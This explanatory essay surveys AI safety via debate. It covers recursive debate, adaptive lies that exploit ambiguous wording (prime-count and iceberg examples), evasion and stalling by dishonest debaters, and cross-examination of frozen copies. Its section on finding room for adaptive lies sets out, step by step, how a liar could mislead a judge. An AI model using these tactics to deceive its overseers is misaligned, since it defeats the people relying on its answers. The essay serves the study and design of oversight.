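# Whether a lying AI debater must keep a whole false picture of the world consistent

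## The debate game and what it means for a lie to be consistent

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides who won. Training on those verdicts should teach the systems to give true answers. Much of the confidence in the method comes from the idea that a liar must make a false answer fit everything else it might have to say, whereas a true answer already fits with other truths. This idea holds only under some debate rules.

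### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the basic game at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge can simply be told to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so if one debater scores 0.5, the other scores −0.5.

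The debaters learn through self-play, in which one model argues both sides and improves by competing against itself, much as Go programs of the period did. Another model can imitate the human judge so that people need not read every debate. After training, the system answers questions without holding a debate. The training aims for an equilibrium that favors honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) specifies that when both debaters play their best responses, neither would get a higher reward from a dishonest answer. In 2018 the only machine experiment was a toy game about images of handwritten digits. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes self-play with language models, which argued about short stories that the judge could not read.

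Nobody has to take the false side in the intended game, but fixing the roles helps the analysis. The honest debater truthfully defends the better answer, and the dishonest debater defends a worse one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects that lying also requires believing the claim is false, and that a model on the true side may not believe what it argues. Belief affects how persuasive a model is, but it matters less for consistency, because a judge sees the same contradiction whatever the debater believes.

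Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited passport service takes two weeks. Neither debater lists the beaches, the temperatures or the other islands. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The full argument for the right destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it.

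A debate transcript is weak evidence when the players are weak. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP that a transcript should convince a judge only if the judge can assume that the losing side would have raised a better objection if there had been one.

### One path through a tree of claims

Free-form argument was a poor way to reach the decisive point. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that, in their work from late 2019, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or changed the subject. The team moved to recursive debate, in which a debater supports a claim with a few subclaims, the debaters settle on one disputed subclaim, and the next round covers only that subclaim. The judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest round.

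Their small example is about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are actually 8. In support, it says that there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 between 10 and 20. The addition is correct, so one of the two counts must be wrong. The honest debater objects to the first, since only 2, 3, 5 and 7 qualify. The dishonest debater then splits the 5 into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects that there is only one between 5 and 10, and the judge can settle this by checking the five numbers from 6 to 10.

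If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, because two correct halves would make a correct total. A debater who knows the true counts can always point to the wrong half. Irving and colleagues had used the same argument for ranges with exponentially many numbers. Each step halves the range until one number remains, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number.

A claim together with its subclaims, their subclaims and so on forms a claim tree. A branch is one subclaim with everything beneath it, a leaf is a claim small enough for the judge to check, and a path is the chain of subclaims that a debate opens. Barnes distinguishes the claim tree from the game tree, which contains every move the debaters could make. This distinction matters for lying because a debater can defend the same claim differently in different parts of the game tree.

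Opening only one path keeps the judge's work small, which is the purpose of the design. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must read. In one of their protocols, a debater claims that a logic circuit outputs 0, and the debate follows one path from the output back to the original input. At an AND gate, that debater picks an input to the gate that they say is 0. At an OR gate, the opponent, who claims the gate gives 1, picks an input that they say is 1. The path ends at one bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. For a circuit 20 gates deep, the judge reads at most 21 bits. More generally, they prove that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

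### Why lying might be hard, and why it might not

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In their best illustration, two people debate whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice, the honest player, says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another explanation. Eventually they disagree about one pixel that Bob cannot plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie, but they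 left formal experiments to others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, had described the same mechanism ten years earlier, without reference to a game, in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). His first example is a pebble, whose minerals and wear carry traces of where it formed and where it has been. Someone who lies to a geologist about which beach it came from may therefore fail in ways that only the geologist can foresee. In his second example, someone pretends to have been on a business trip and, when asked what it was about, says it was for confidential negotiations with a major client. The listener takes this as a promotion and offers to call the boss to say thanks, so the liar must also claim that the boss is out of the office.

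The strongest form of the hope for debate combines the two. Facts are so interconnected that nobody can list in advance everything a false claim would contradict. The opponent is as capable as the liar, knows the truth and chooses which claims to challenge. Irving and colleagues also let a debater win by exposing a flaw in *one* of the other's arguments, even if the rest are good. So the liar must invent answers that hold up when the opponent looks for flaws, while the honest debater only has to report what it knows. CeSIA's *Debate*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes a general expectation that the honest model will find it easier to keep its story straight and the dishonest one will struggle with the details it has made up.

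However, a liar only has to answer the questions someone asks. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay immediately raised this objection. One remarked that people rarely check even blatant lies. Another imagined an AI that had changed its own goals, arrived at one that would end human life, and denied it. This reader saw no way to expose the lie until the AI acted. Yudkowsky wrote that not all lies are discovered, and his follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), reports a problem with his pebble example. He had suggested that a geologist would catch someone passing off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble, but a geologist replied that most driveway pebbles come from beaches.

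Debate researchers have raised similar doubts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that on questions such as where to have dinner, or which of two immigration policies is better, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater caught lying, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. Consistency also doesn't hinder a debater who misleads with true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict still leaves debaters free to choose which correct claims to present and how to frame them.

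The listeners in Yudkowsky's examples can check claims against the world themselves, by calling the boss or picking up the stone. A debate judge has mostly the debaters' words, along one path through the possible arguments. The hope that lies will be exposed therefore applies to debate only to the extent that the rules give the judge similar ways to check.

### Three grades of consistency

"The liar must stay consistent" can mean three different things, which a debate about the number of primes from 1 to 1,048,576 can illustrate. The true count is 82,025, and the dishonest debater says 82,026. The original claim splits into a binary tree of depth 20, with one leaf for each number and 2,097,151 claims in total. A debate opens 20 levels and shows the judge 41 of those claims: the original one and two subclaims at each level.

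- *Consistent on the path* means that the liar's statements agree with each other along the branches actually opened. Here that covers 41 claims, and the liar could have had a different story ready for each of the other 1,048,575 paths.
- *Fixed across branches* means that the liar gives the same answer to the same question whichever branch the debate has opened. All 2,097,151 claims then have one settled content, including the meaning of their words.
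- *Consistent everywhere* means that the full set of the liar's possible answers would pass every local check the judge could make. There are 1,048,575 additions to check and 1,048,576 leaves.

The small prime example shows how a liar's answer can be consistent within each branch of a debate but change between branches. The dishonest debater claimed 3 primes up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10", without saying whether "between" includes 5. If the honest debater attacks the second count, the liar can say that 5 is included, so 5 and 7 make two. If the honest debater attacks the addition because the ranges overlap and 5 counts twice, the liar can say that 5 is not included. Each reply agrees with everything else in its own branch, and the judge sees only one of them. This is an adaptive lie, a false answer that the liar makes up or reinterprets after seeing which branch is open. Barnes and colleagues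 used the example to introduce cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that does not know which attack is coming.

A liar whose answers are fixed across branches may still fail a check. Suppose it always calls one particular composite number prime, includes it in its counts of primes, and otherwise tells the truth. The leaf for that number is false, and so is every count above it, up to the total, which makes 21 false claims, one at each level, among 2,097,130 true ones. The first lie requires the other 20, but they all fall on a single path up the tree, and only one local check in the whole tree fails.

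The liar cannot repair that last failure in this tree. If every leaf and every addition is right, then every count one level above the leaves is right, then every count above those, and after 20 such steps the total is right. So if the total is false, at least one check must fail, however the liar arranges its answers. Likewise, if a claim follows from its local checks, no false version of it can be consistent everywhere. This guarantees that a flaw exists, but not that the opponent can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the flaw, even knowing that there is one.

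Without the test for primes at the leaves, the guarantee disappears. If only the additions can be checked, a liar can claim any total from 0 to 1,048,576 and fill in the tree to match, making the false account consistent everywhere. Irving and colleagues give the simplest case, a coin flip whose result nobody ever reveals. A debater can tell a complete and consistent story for either "heads" or "tails", so debate cannot usefully choose between them. The driveway pebble is a milder case, because the geologist's check was real but did not test the fact in dispute.

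### PSPACE and NEXP

Theorists describe the power of a debate protocol by the class of problems it can decide, and two classes recur. The first, PSPACE, contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation runs. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example, and so is the prime count. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE with a judge who works in polynomial time. Their proof treats a debate as a chain of alternating choices, in which there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice, and so on, until the judge says yes. Alice picks each statement after hearing Bob's last reply, and nothing in the chain requires it to match what she would have said after a different reply.

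NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, though the proofs themselves may be exponentially long. It includes all of PSPACE, and most theorists believe that it is larger. A standard example is deciding whether the points of an exponentially large network can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, where a short rule determines which points are neighbours. The proof is the complete list of colours, and the judge can check one part of it by asking for the colours of two neighbours. A debater who may choose colours after hearing which pair the judge wants can always pass by answering "red" and "blue", even if no proper colouring exists. But if every point has a fixed colour and no proper colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours must match.

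In these terms, moving from PSPACE to NEXP means that a debater must commit to one enormous object instead of giving a fresh answer on each path. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination achieves this. But the theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present the classes as analogies. Barnes likewise said on AXRP that no real model can solve arbitrary problems in NEXP, and that the original claim concerned problems whose answers both debaters already know.

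## Find out what a liar must keep consistent when earlier answers do not bind it

If the rules only require a debater's answers to fit what it has already said on the open path, whether this freedom helps a liar depends mostly on how large its statements are. When every statement fits into the debate in full, the liar can make up its story as it goes but can still lose to an opponent who knows the truth. If the statements are too large to fit, the liar has to shorten them, and it can wait until it hears the challenge to decide what the short version meant.

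### Halving a computation

Irving and colleagues describe how a debate can find the error when a dishonest debater claims the wrong final state for a computer that starts in a known state and runs for 2^n steps. A state is everything the computer holds in memory at one moment, and each state determines the next. The liar first gives the state halfway through the run. The opponent picks the half that it says contains an error, the liar gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until only one step is left. The judge checks that step against the computer's rules.

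Being free to invent each midpoint on the spot doesn't help the liar, because at least one half of a false interval must be false, as with the prime counts.

An opponent who knows the true run can find a false half by comparing the stated midpoint with the true one. The opponent challenges the second half if the stated midpoint is true and the first half if it is false. Either way, the disputed interval starts with a true state and ends with a false one.

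With n = 20, the run has 1,048,576 steps. Suppose the liar first describes step 524,288 truthfully. The opponent challenges the second half, so the liar must describe step 786,432, and this time it makes something up. The opponent then challenges the stretch from 524,288 to 786,432, whose midpoint is step 655,360. After 20 challenges, the interval is one step long, and the liar has stated 20 midpoints and a final state, which is 21 of the 1,048,576 states that follow the start.

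The liar has some control over where the debate ends, but it cannot avoid a false step altogether. If it gives the true state at every midpoint, the opponent always challenges the second half, and they finish at the last step of the run. If it gives a false state every time, they finish at the first step, where the liar claims that the computer moves from the known start to a state that does not follow from it.

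In this debate, the liar never needs a whole false history of the computation, and it doesn't even have to answer the same question twice. For example, the state at step 786,432 comes up only after the opponent has challenged the second half of the run. The liar has to be consistent only along the path of the opponent's challenges, and it still loses. The honest debater wins because at least one half of a false interval is always false, so a perfect memory would not help the liar.

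Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, calculate how much time this takes for a computation with T steps and a memory of size S. The honest debater needs time on the order of T log T, not much more than running the computation once, and it wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge's time grows as S log T. Doubling the number of steps adds one round, whereas doubling the memory doubles the length of every statement. The start, the end and 20 midpoints take 22,000 bits if each state takes 1,000 bits, but 22 billion if each state takes a billion, which is too much for a human judge to read.

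The result also requires an opponent who can tell which half is false. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* examines arguments whose flaws neither debater can locate, and halving does not protect against those.

Chance causes a different problem. Irving and colleagues point out that if each step of a simulation includes some randomness, a liar can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. For example, a counter that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at random 1,048,576 times will usually end within two or three thousand of zero. A liar could claim that it went up every time and ended at 1,048,576. Each upward step is possible, so the judge will find no false step.

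In this example, the honest debater could object that the counter climbs too steadily, but Irving and colleagues do not believe such a giveaway exists in general. The debaters could also fix the random seed, the number from which a program derives all its chance outcomes, in advance. This would make the run deterministic again, but Irving and colleagues think practical systems would probably fail to learn that version of the game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have both debaters contribute to each random number, so neither controls it.

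### A claim with two meanings

Each midpoint in the halving debate ends the first half and begins the second. A midpoint written out in full is the same state in both halves, but a short description may refer to a different state in each, which would make an adaptive lie useful.

The word "between" is ambiguous in the prime-counting debate from Barnes and colleagues. The liar supports its false count of five primes up to 10 with "3 up to 5" and "2 between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if "between" includes 5, which the first count already included.

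| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Is the count of 2 right? | Do 3 and 2 add up to the primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because 5 counts twice |
| 5 is not included | 7 | No | Yes, the ranges fit together |

Each meaning makes one part of the argument fail, but the honest debater has to choose which part to attack before the liar chooses a meaning.

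Raising both objections would not help much under the rules Barnes and colleagues used. Only one objection goes forward to the next round, and to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose which. They also told the judge to focus on the final round and use the earlier ones for context. A judge who follows that instruction can easily miss that a word meant something different two rounds earlier.

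Barnes and colleagues also give the general form of the trick. The liar wants to establish a false claim Y. It argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two readings:

- X1 is true but does not imply Y.
- X2 implies Y but is false.

The liar says it meant X1 if the opponent challenges the truth of X, and X2 if the opponent challenges the step from X to Y. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

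No single reading could survive both challenges, because if X were true and implied Y, then Y would be true. The same reasoning guarantees a false half in the halving debate, and it would defeat a liar who had to choose one reading in advance. But a liar who can choose after hearing the challenge only needs some reading for each possible challenge. An argument with ten places to attack needs at most ten defenses, and they don't have to agree with each other, since the debate will cover only one of the ten places.

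In the prime example, the honest debater can easily fix this by asking whether 5 is in the range before choosing an objection, since the judge can read the answer in a second. Barnes and colleagues accept that having two readings is not necessarily a problem in itself. It becomes a problem when a full explanation of X is longer than the judge can read, because at least two readings then always remain and the liar can pick between them.

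The judge can't rule against every debater who makes an ambiguous claim, because the honest debater has the same word limit and will be ambiguous too. Recursive debate also makes ambiguity more likely, because it gives the judge a small piece of an argument without the surrounding context, which would often have settled what the words meant.

One commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues described a guessing game that works the same way. One player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to narrow it down. The first player can cheat by switching to a new word whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits all the answers so far. The answers never contradict each other, even though the word changes during the game.

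### The iceberg debate

Barnes and colleagues met this problem in a real physics debate about what happens when air escapes from a large bubble inside an iceberg floating in a tub of water. One debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

The conclusion is false. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighed almost nothing, so the total displacement stays practically the same. But more of the *ice* is now under water, because trapped air used to fill some of the space below the waterline. So "the displacement of the iceberg increases" is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but this doesn't imply that any water spills. An increase would make water spill if "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together, but there is no such increase. The debater used the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement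 increases and the second to defend the claim that water spills.

Asking about the word "iceberg" would not have removed all the ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues list several other ways to read "the displacement due to the iceberg":

- It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the amount of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside.
- "Weight" could mean the downward force or mass times gravity, which differ a little because air also holds the iceberg up slightly.
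- The phrase could cover displaced air as well as displaced water.

With the choice between ice alone and ice with air, this makes four choices, and even two options for each would give up to 16 readings. Any one of the choices could affect whether a statement about displacement is correct.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. It would have to say that its opponent first used the claim to show that the total amount of displaced water rises, and is now defending only the part due to the ice. The explanation that Barnes and colleagues wrote out takes about 220 of the 250 characters a debater had for all its objections in a round. They found that such explanations might work sometimes but did not seem to work reliably. They expected the problem to get much worse with harder subjects, since volume and displacement are fairly simple ideas that a judge can understand.

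### Computer states too large to write down

Barnes and colleagues formalize the problem with one change to the halving debate, which is to make the computer's state larger than everything the judge could read in the whole debate. So the liar can only give a short description of each state, and many exact states fit that description.

In the first round, the honest debater still knows what to ask. Barnes and colleagues assume that the start of the run and its claimed end are fixed, that exactly one midpoint follows from the start, and that exactly one leads to the claimed end. Because the claimed end is false, these two midpoints differ in at least one bit, and the honest debater asks the liar for a bit where they differ.

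A single question is enough to identify a false half. If the answer matches the midpoint that follows from the start, that midpoint cannot lead to the claimed end, so the second half is false. If the answer matches the other midpoint, the first half is false. Barnes and colleagues print these two cases the other way round, but the argument works only in this order.

After another round or two, both ends of the interval can be vague. For example, the liar may have only loosely described the states a quarter of the way and halfway through the run, and it now describes the midpoint between them just as loosely. Exponentially many exact midpoints may follow from some reading of the earlier state, and exponentially many may lead to some reading of the later state, even if none does both. The honest debater still knows that every reading makes one of the halves false, but it doesn't know which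 half, because that depends on a reading the liar hasn't chosen yet.

A made-up example shows why questions about single bits stop working. Suppose a state has a million bits. Midpoints with an even number of ones can follow from the earlier state, and those with an odd number can lead to the later state, but no midpoint can do both. After answering questions about 999,999 of the bits, the liar can still make the number of ones even or odd by choosing the last bit. The honest debater could ask directly whether the number is even, but the judge could not check the answer by reading the state. Barnes and colleagues conclude that a polynomial number of questions is not enough to isolate the false half.

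Better questioning would not remove this limit entirely. Barnes and colleagues explain that a computer could work out who wins a perfectly played debate by trying every possible move in turn. It would only need to store the line of play it was examining, which takes about as much memory as the transcript. So if a debate of this kind can settle a question, a computer with roughly that much memory could settle it too. Debate cannot settle questions that need more memory, so it cannot go beyond PSPACE when earlier answers do not bind the debaters.

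### What liars gained in experiments

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues measured how much a liar gains from choosing its lie late. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. In one version, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start and won if the judge preferred that digit to the true one. In the other, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

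| Pixels revealed | Judge correct when the liar names its digit first | Judge correct when the liar can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 59.7% |

With four pixels, the liar's success rate rose from 14.8% to 40.3%. The comparison is clean because the two versions differ only in when the liar has to settle on a digit. The rate rose even though there were only nine wrong digits to choose from and nobody could lie about a pixel. A liar debating in words has far more alternatives, but the experiment cannot show how many of them would convince a person.

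In 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates in which two people who understood the question well, one honest and one dishonest, stood in for highly capable AI systems. After trying several subjects, the team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team liked these questions because they use concepts that the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing.

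In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with how well judges did before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters, and the debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

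After this, Barnes and colleagues set a stricter target. Judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted the participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. They became convinced that their existing procedure would not meet these goals and began to redesign the rules.

The main reason was evasion, which often kept the honest debater from steering the debate to the flaw in the liar's argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The liar asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then asked about a different part of the honest debater's answer. Barnes and colleagues read this as a way to stall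 and take control of the debate.

A liar who evades in this way has even less to keep consistent than one who adapts its lies, because it hasn't given an answer that a later one could contradict. Judges also struggled to keep track of which questions each side had answered. In many debates, each side ended up repeating the most persuasive part of its case.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* includes a simple model in which the liar stalls by raising an unlikely problem with the true answer. The honest debater then has to use a turn to show that an equally unlikely fact cancels out the problem. If the liar can do this often enough, the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

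Some dishonest debaters in 2019 hardly needed to make false statements. Barnes and colleagues report that these debaters often broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Looking for inconsistencies would not have exposed them. The honest side did worse when it could only attack such a framework than when it presented its own case, so the team changed the rules to have both debaters write their arguments at the same time and then attack each other's.

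The team also considered formal styles of argument, recursive structures and making debaters commit to claims in advance. All of these raised the problem of ambiguity, because a debater could commit to a sentence and decide later what it meant. Barnes and colleagues responded by letting the opponent ask frozen copies of a debater what the debater had meant.

Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these debates, and later in 2019 they tested new rules mostly among themselves. Their evidence shows what a determined liar can get away with, but not how often. What a liar can get away with may also depend on the subject, since judges of physics debates rely on the debaters to explain unfamiliar concepts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters again wrote free text but could quote evidence, so the judge saw some wording that the liar had not written and could not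 redefine as easily.

### How to find room for adaptive lies in a protocol

A designer can look for adaptive lies before running any debates, by taking the liar's side on paper.

1. Choose a question whose answer you know, and write an argument for a wrong answer within the protocol's real length limits.
2. List every place where an opponent could attack it. Include each subclaim, and also each step from the subclaims to the claim they support. In the prime example, the attack on the addition is easy to forget.
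3. Write the best reply to each attack separately, without trying to make the replies agree.
4. Compare the replies. Because the conclusion is false, either at least one reply fails or some word has changed its meaning between replies. A failed reply means that the opponent has a way to win. A changed meaning is an opening for an adaptive lie.
5. For each word that changed, estimate how much text would fix its meaning, and compare this with what the judge will read. One short question settles "between 5 and 10". "The displacement due to the iceberg" takes several, and a large computer state may never fit.
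6. Check when the debater has to give that explanation and who picks the next branch. An explanation that comes after the choice of branch does not restrict the liar. If the liar also picks the branch, it can steer toward the attack that it answers best.
7. Look for steps with more than one acceptable outcome, such as random events or estimates. If the liar picks the outcome each time, it may reach a very unlikely result without a single step that the judge would reject.
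8. Replace each reply with a counter-question or a complaint about the wording. If the rules let the debate continue as though the debater had answered, a liar can avoid making any statement that the opponent could use against it.

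## Hold a debater to its earlier answers

An adaptive lie works because the liar hears the challenge before it has to explain what it meant. Cross-examination removes this advantage by asking a copy of the liar that has not heard the challenge to explain instead. This is possible because whoever runs an AI system can save it at any moment and restart it from there, which nobody can do with a human debater.

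Barnes told Filan (2021) that she first considered making each debater write down every claim it would want to use, then letting it argue only by pointing to items on the list. She gave this up because an argument can branch in too many ways to write down, especially when an opponent is looking for a question the list does not cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that does not know what was said later in the debate.

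### Questioning a frozen copy

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote, cross-examination goes as follows:

1. A debater makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of that debater immediately afterwards.
2. The debate moves on. The copy learns nothing about later objections or about which branch the debate opens.
3. The opponent writes a question of at most 200 characters about the statement, and the copy answers within the same limit.
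4. The opponent can restart the copy and ask again, up to about ten times. No run of the copy sees what another run answered.
5. The opponent picks one of the answers and quotes it to the judge, together with the question, in place of an argument.

The opponent can ask about a claim, an objection or an earlier answer from cross-examination. The questioning happens outside the debate that the judge reads, so only the quoted answers take up the judge's time.

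Barnes told Filan that under these rules, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. If the author explains it differently three rounds later, the opponent can check the new explanation against the copy.

In the prime-counting debate, the liar relied on the two meanings of "between 5 and 10". Before objecting to anything, the honest debater asks a copy of the liar to write out the phrase using "<", ">" and "=". In Barnes and colleagues' example, the copy answers that it means above 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then objects to the second count and quotes the answer in the next round, so the liar can no longer include 5. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count and objected to the addition instead.

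If the copy always gives the same meaning, that meaning makes some part of the argument false, and the honest debater can attack that part. If the copy gives different meanings on different runs, the honest debater can show the judge that the liar contradicts itself. The same holds for any claim that is true in one sense but supports the conclusion only in another.

Barnes and colleagues also work through the iceberg debate. The honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. If the usual answer is "only ice", the honest debater attacks the step from higher displacement to spilled water. If the usual answer is "ice and air", it attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. The honest debater can now use a short quotation in place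 of the long explanation that used up most of its text.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they give no win rates. The case for it is mostly theoretical.

### Asking the same question several times

A liar might hope to escape by having its copies answer at random. On a yes-or-no question, though, one answer must come up at least half of the time. Call this the usual answer, and suppose that a copy gives it with probability p, which is more than 1/2. If the liar later needs the other answer, the opponent puts the question to the copy m times. The chance that at least one run gives the usual answer, and so contradicts the liar, is

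1 − (1 − p)^m, which is greater than 1 − 2^−m.

Five questions therefore expose the liar with a chance of more than 96%, and ten with a chance of more than 99.9%. If p is exactly one half, the chance equals 1 − 2^−m. The liar is safe only if the answer it needs is the usual one, and an opponent who knows the usual answer will choose a branch where that answer counts against the liar.

The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the debater could see its answers from other runs, it could choose at random in the first and repeat that choice in the rest, so asking ten times would reveal no more than asking once.

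Repeated questions can also hurt an honest debater. Suppose it misreads a question 1% of the time. Over ten runs, it has a nearly 10% chance of giving at least one wrong answer, and the opponent may quote only that one. A protocol could reduce this risk by showing the judge all ten answers. Nine matching answers and one different one look like a slip, while an even split looks like an attempt to keep two meanings available.

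### A debater shown to have lied loses

A contradiction proves that at least one of two answers is wrong, but not which one, and the judge may know too little physics to work it out. Barnes and colleagues therefore tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Under this assumption, a debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that it lied or misled, and the judge can accept any claim both debaters agree on. The judge can then look for one proven lie, which may be much easier than weighing two long arguments.

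The assumption will often be false, since both debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best way to play if the judge prefers it to each dishonest strategy more than half of the time, no matter how the judge decides between two liars.

It may matter for training, however. Two models that both lie a lot might get no reward for lying slightly less, so they might never learn to be honest. One reader of the post replied that the debater who lies more blatantly will tend to get caught first, which would reward small improvements. But the reader also warned that a debater caught on one point will argue that the point is irrelevant. The judge then has to decide how much a lie on a side issue should count.

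### Why separate copies raise the limit from PSPACE to NEXP

Theorists constrained liars by separating them long before AI debate. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. Gutoski (2010) recounts in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* that with one prover, the checker can settle every problem in PSPACE. Adding a second prover that cooperates with the first but cannot communicate with it during the questioning extends this to every problem in NEXP. Gutoski credits the two-prover result to Babai, Fortnow and Lund and to Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser.

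Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed how a checker can make separate provers act like a fixed written proof. The checker puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one of them at random and repeats it to the other. The second prover gets only that question, so its answer cannot depend on the rest. Its possible answers therefore form a fixed table, like a written proof, with one entry for each question. If the first prover departs from the table on even one of ten questions, the checker has at least a one-in-ten chance of repeating that question and seeing the mismatch. Repeating the whole procedure raises the chance of finding a mismatch.

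A frozen copy of the debater serves the same purpose as the prover who hears only one question. It answers without knowing how the debate has gone so far, so it cannot adapt its answers to that history, as the live debater may.

Exponentially long proofs create another problem, because a checker reading random places would almost never find an error that occurs in only one place. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this by asking for the proof in an algebraic form in which any error spreads to many places. Debate doesn't need this form if the opponent knows where the error is and can lead the judge to it.

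The provers must also answer separately. Gutoski studies no-signalling provers, whose answers may be coordinated in ways that depend on both questions, as long as neither prover's own answer reveals anything about the other's question. In the three-colour problem from NEXP, such a pair could return two different random colours when the checker asks about neighbouring points, and the same random colour when it asks both about the same point. Each prover's own answer is equally likely to be any of the three colours, so it reveals nothing about the other's question. Together the provers pass every check without answering from a fixed list of colours, even if the network has no proper colouring.

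With two no-signalling provers and one round of questions, the checker can settle only problems in PSPACE. Gutoski proves that this remains true when two such teams compete. In cross-examination, hiding the branch from each copy is therefore not enough if the copies can coordinate their answers through a shared memory. Sharing random numbers chosen in advance is harmless, because each draw still gives one fixed table.

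Barnes and colleagues apply the idea to the computer whose states are too large to write down. Before the debate starts, the system saves a copy of the liar. This copy has a usual answer to the question "is this bit 0 or 1?" for every bit of memory at every step of the run. Together, the usual answers describe a complete history of the run.

Because the liar's final state is false, this history must break the computer's rules somewhere. The honest debater knows how the copy would answer, so it knows where the history goes wrong and can choose the half containing that error each time. The liar's descriptions can stay as vague as before. After enough halvings, the debate is about a single step. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read, and the liar has to state them. If they match the copy's usual answers, the judge sees a step that breaks the rules. If one of them differs,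 the honest debater asks the copy about that bit several times and quotes the contradiction.

The copy must come from the start of the debate, because a later copy's answers may depend on which branches the debate has already opened. A copy saved after three rounds can settle what the debater meant in round three, but it does not hold the debater to one set of answers across the whole tree.

This argument requires the honest debater to know the usual answer to exponentially many questions and find the error among them. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if debaters can compute only for polynomial time, people can trust their conclusions only on problems in a class called MA. These are problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a checker can verify quickly with the help of random choices. MA lies inside PSPACE, so for realistic debaters the gain from binding answers may be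 much smaller than the theorem suggests.

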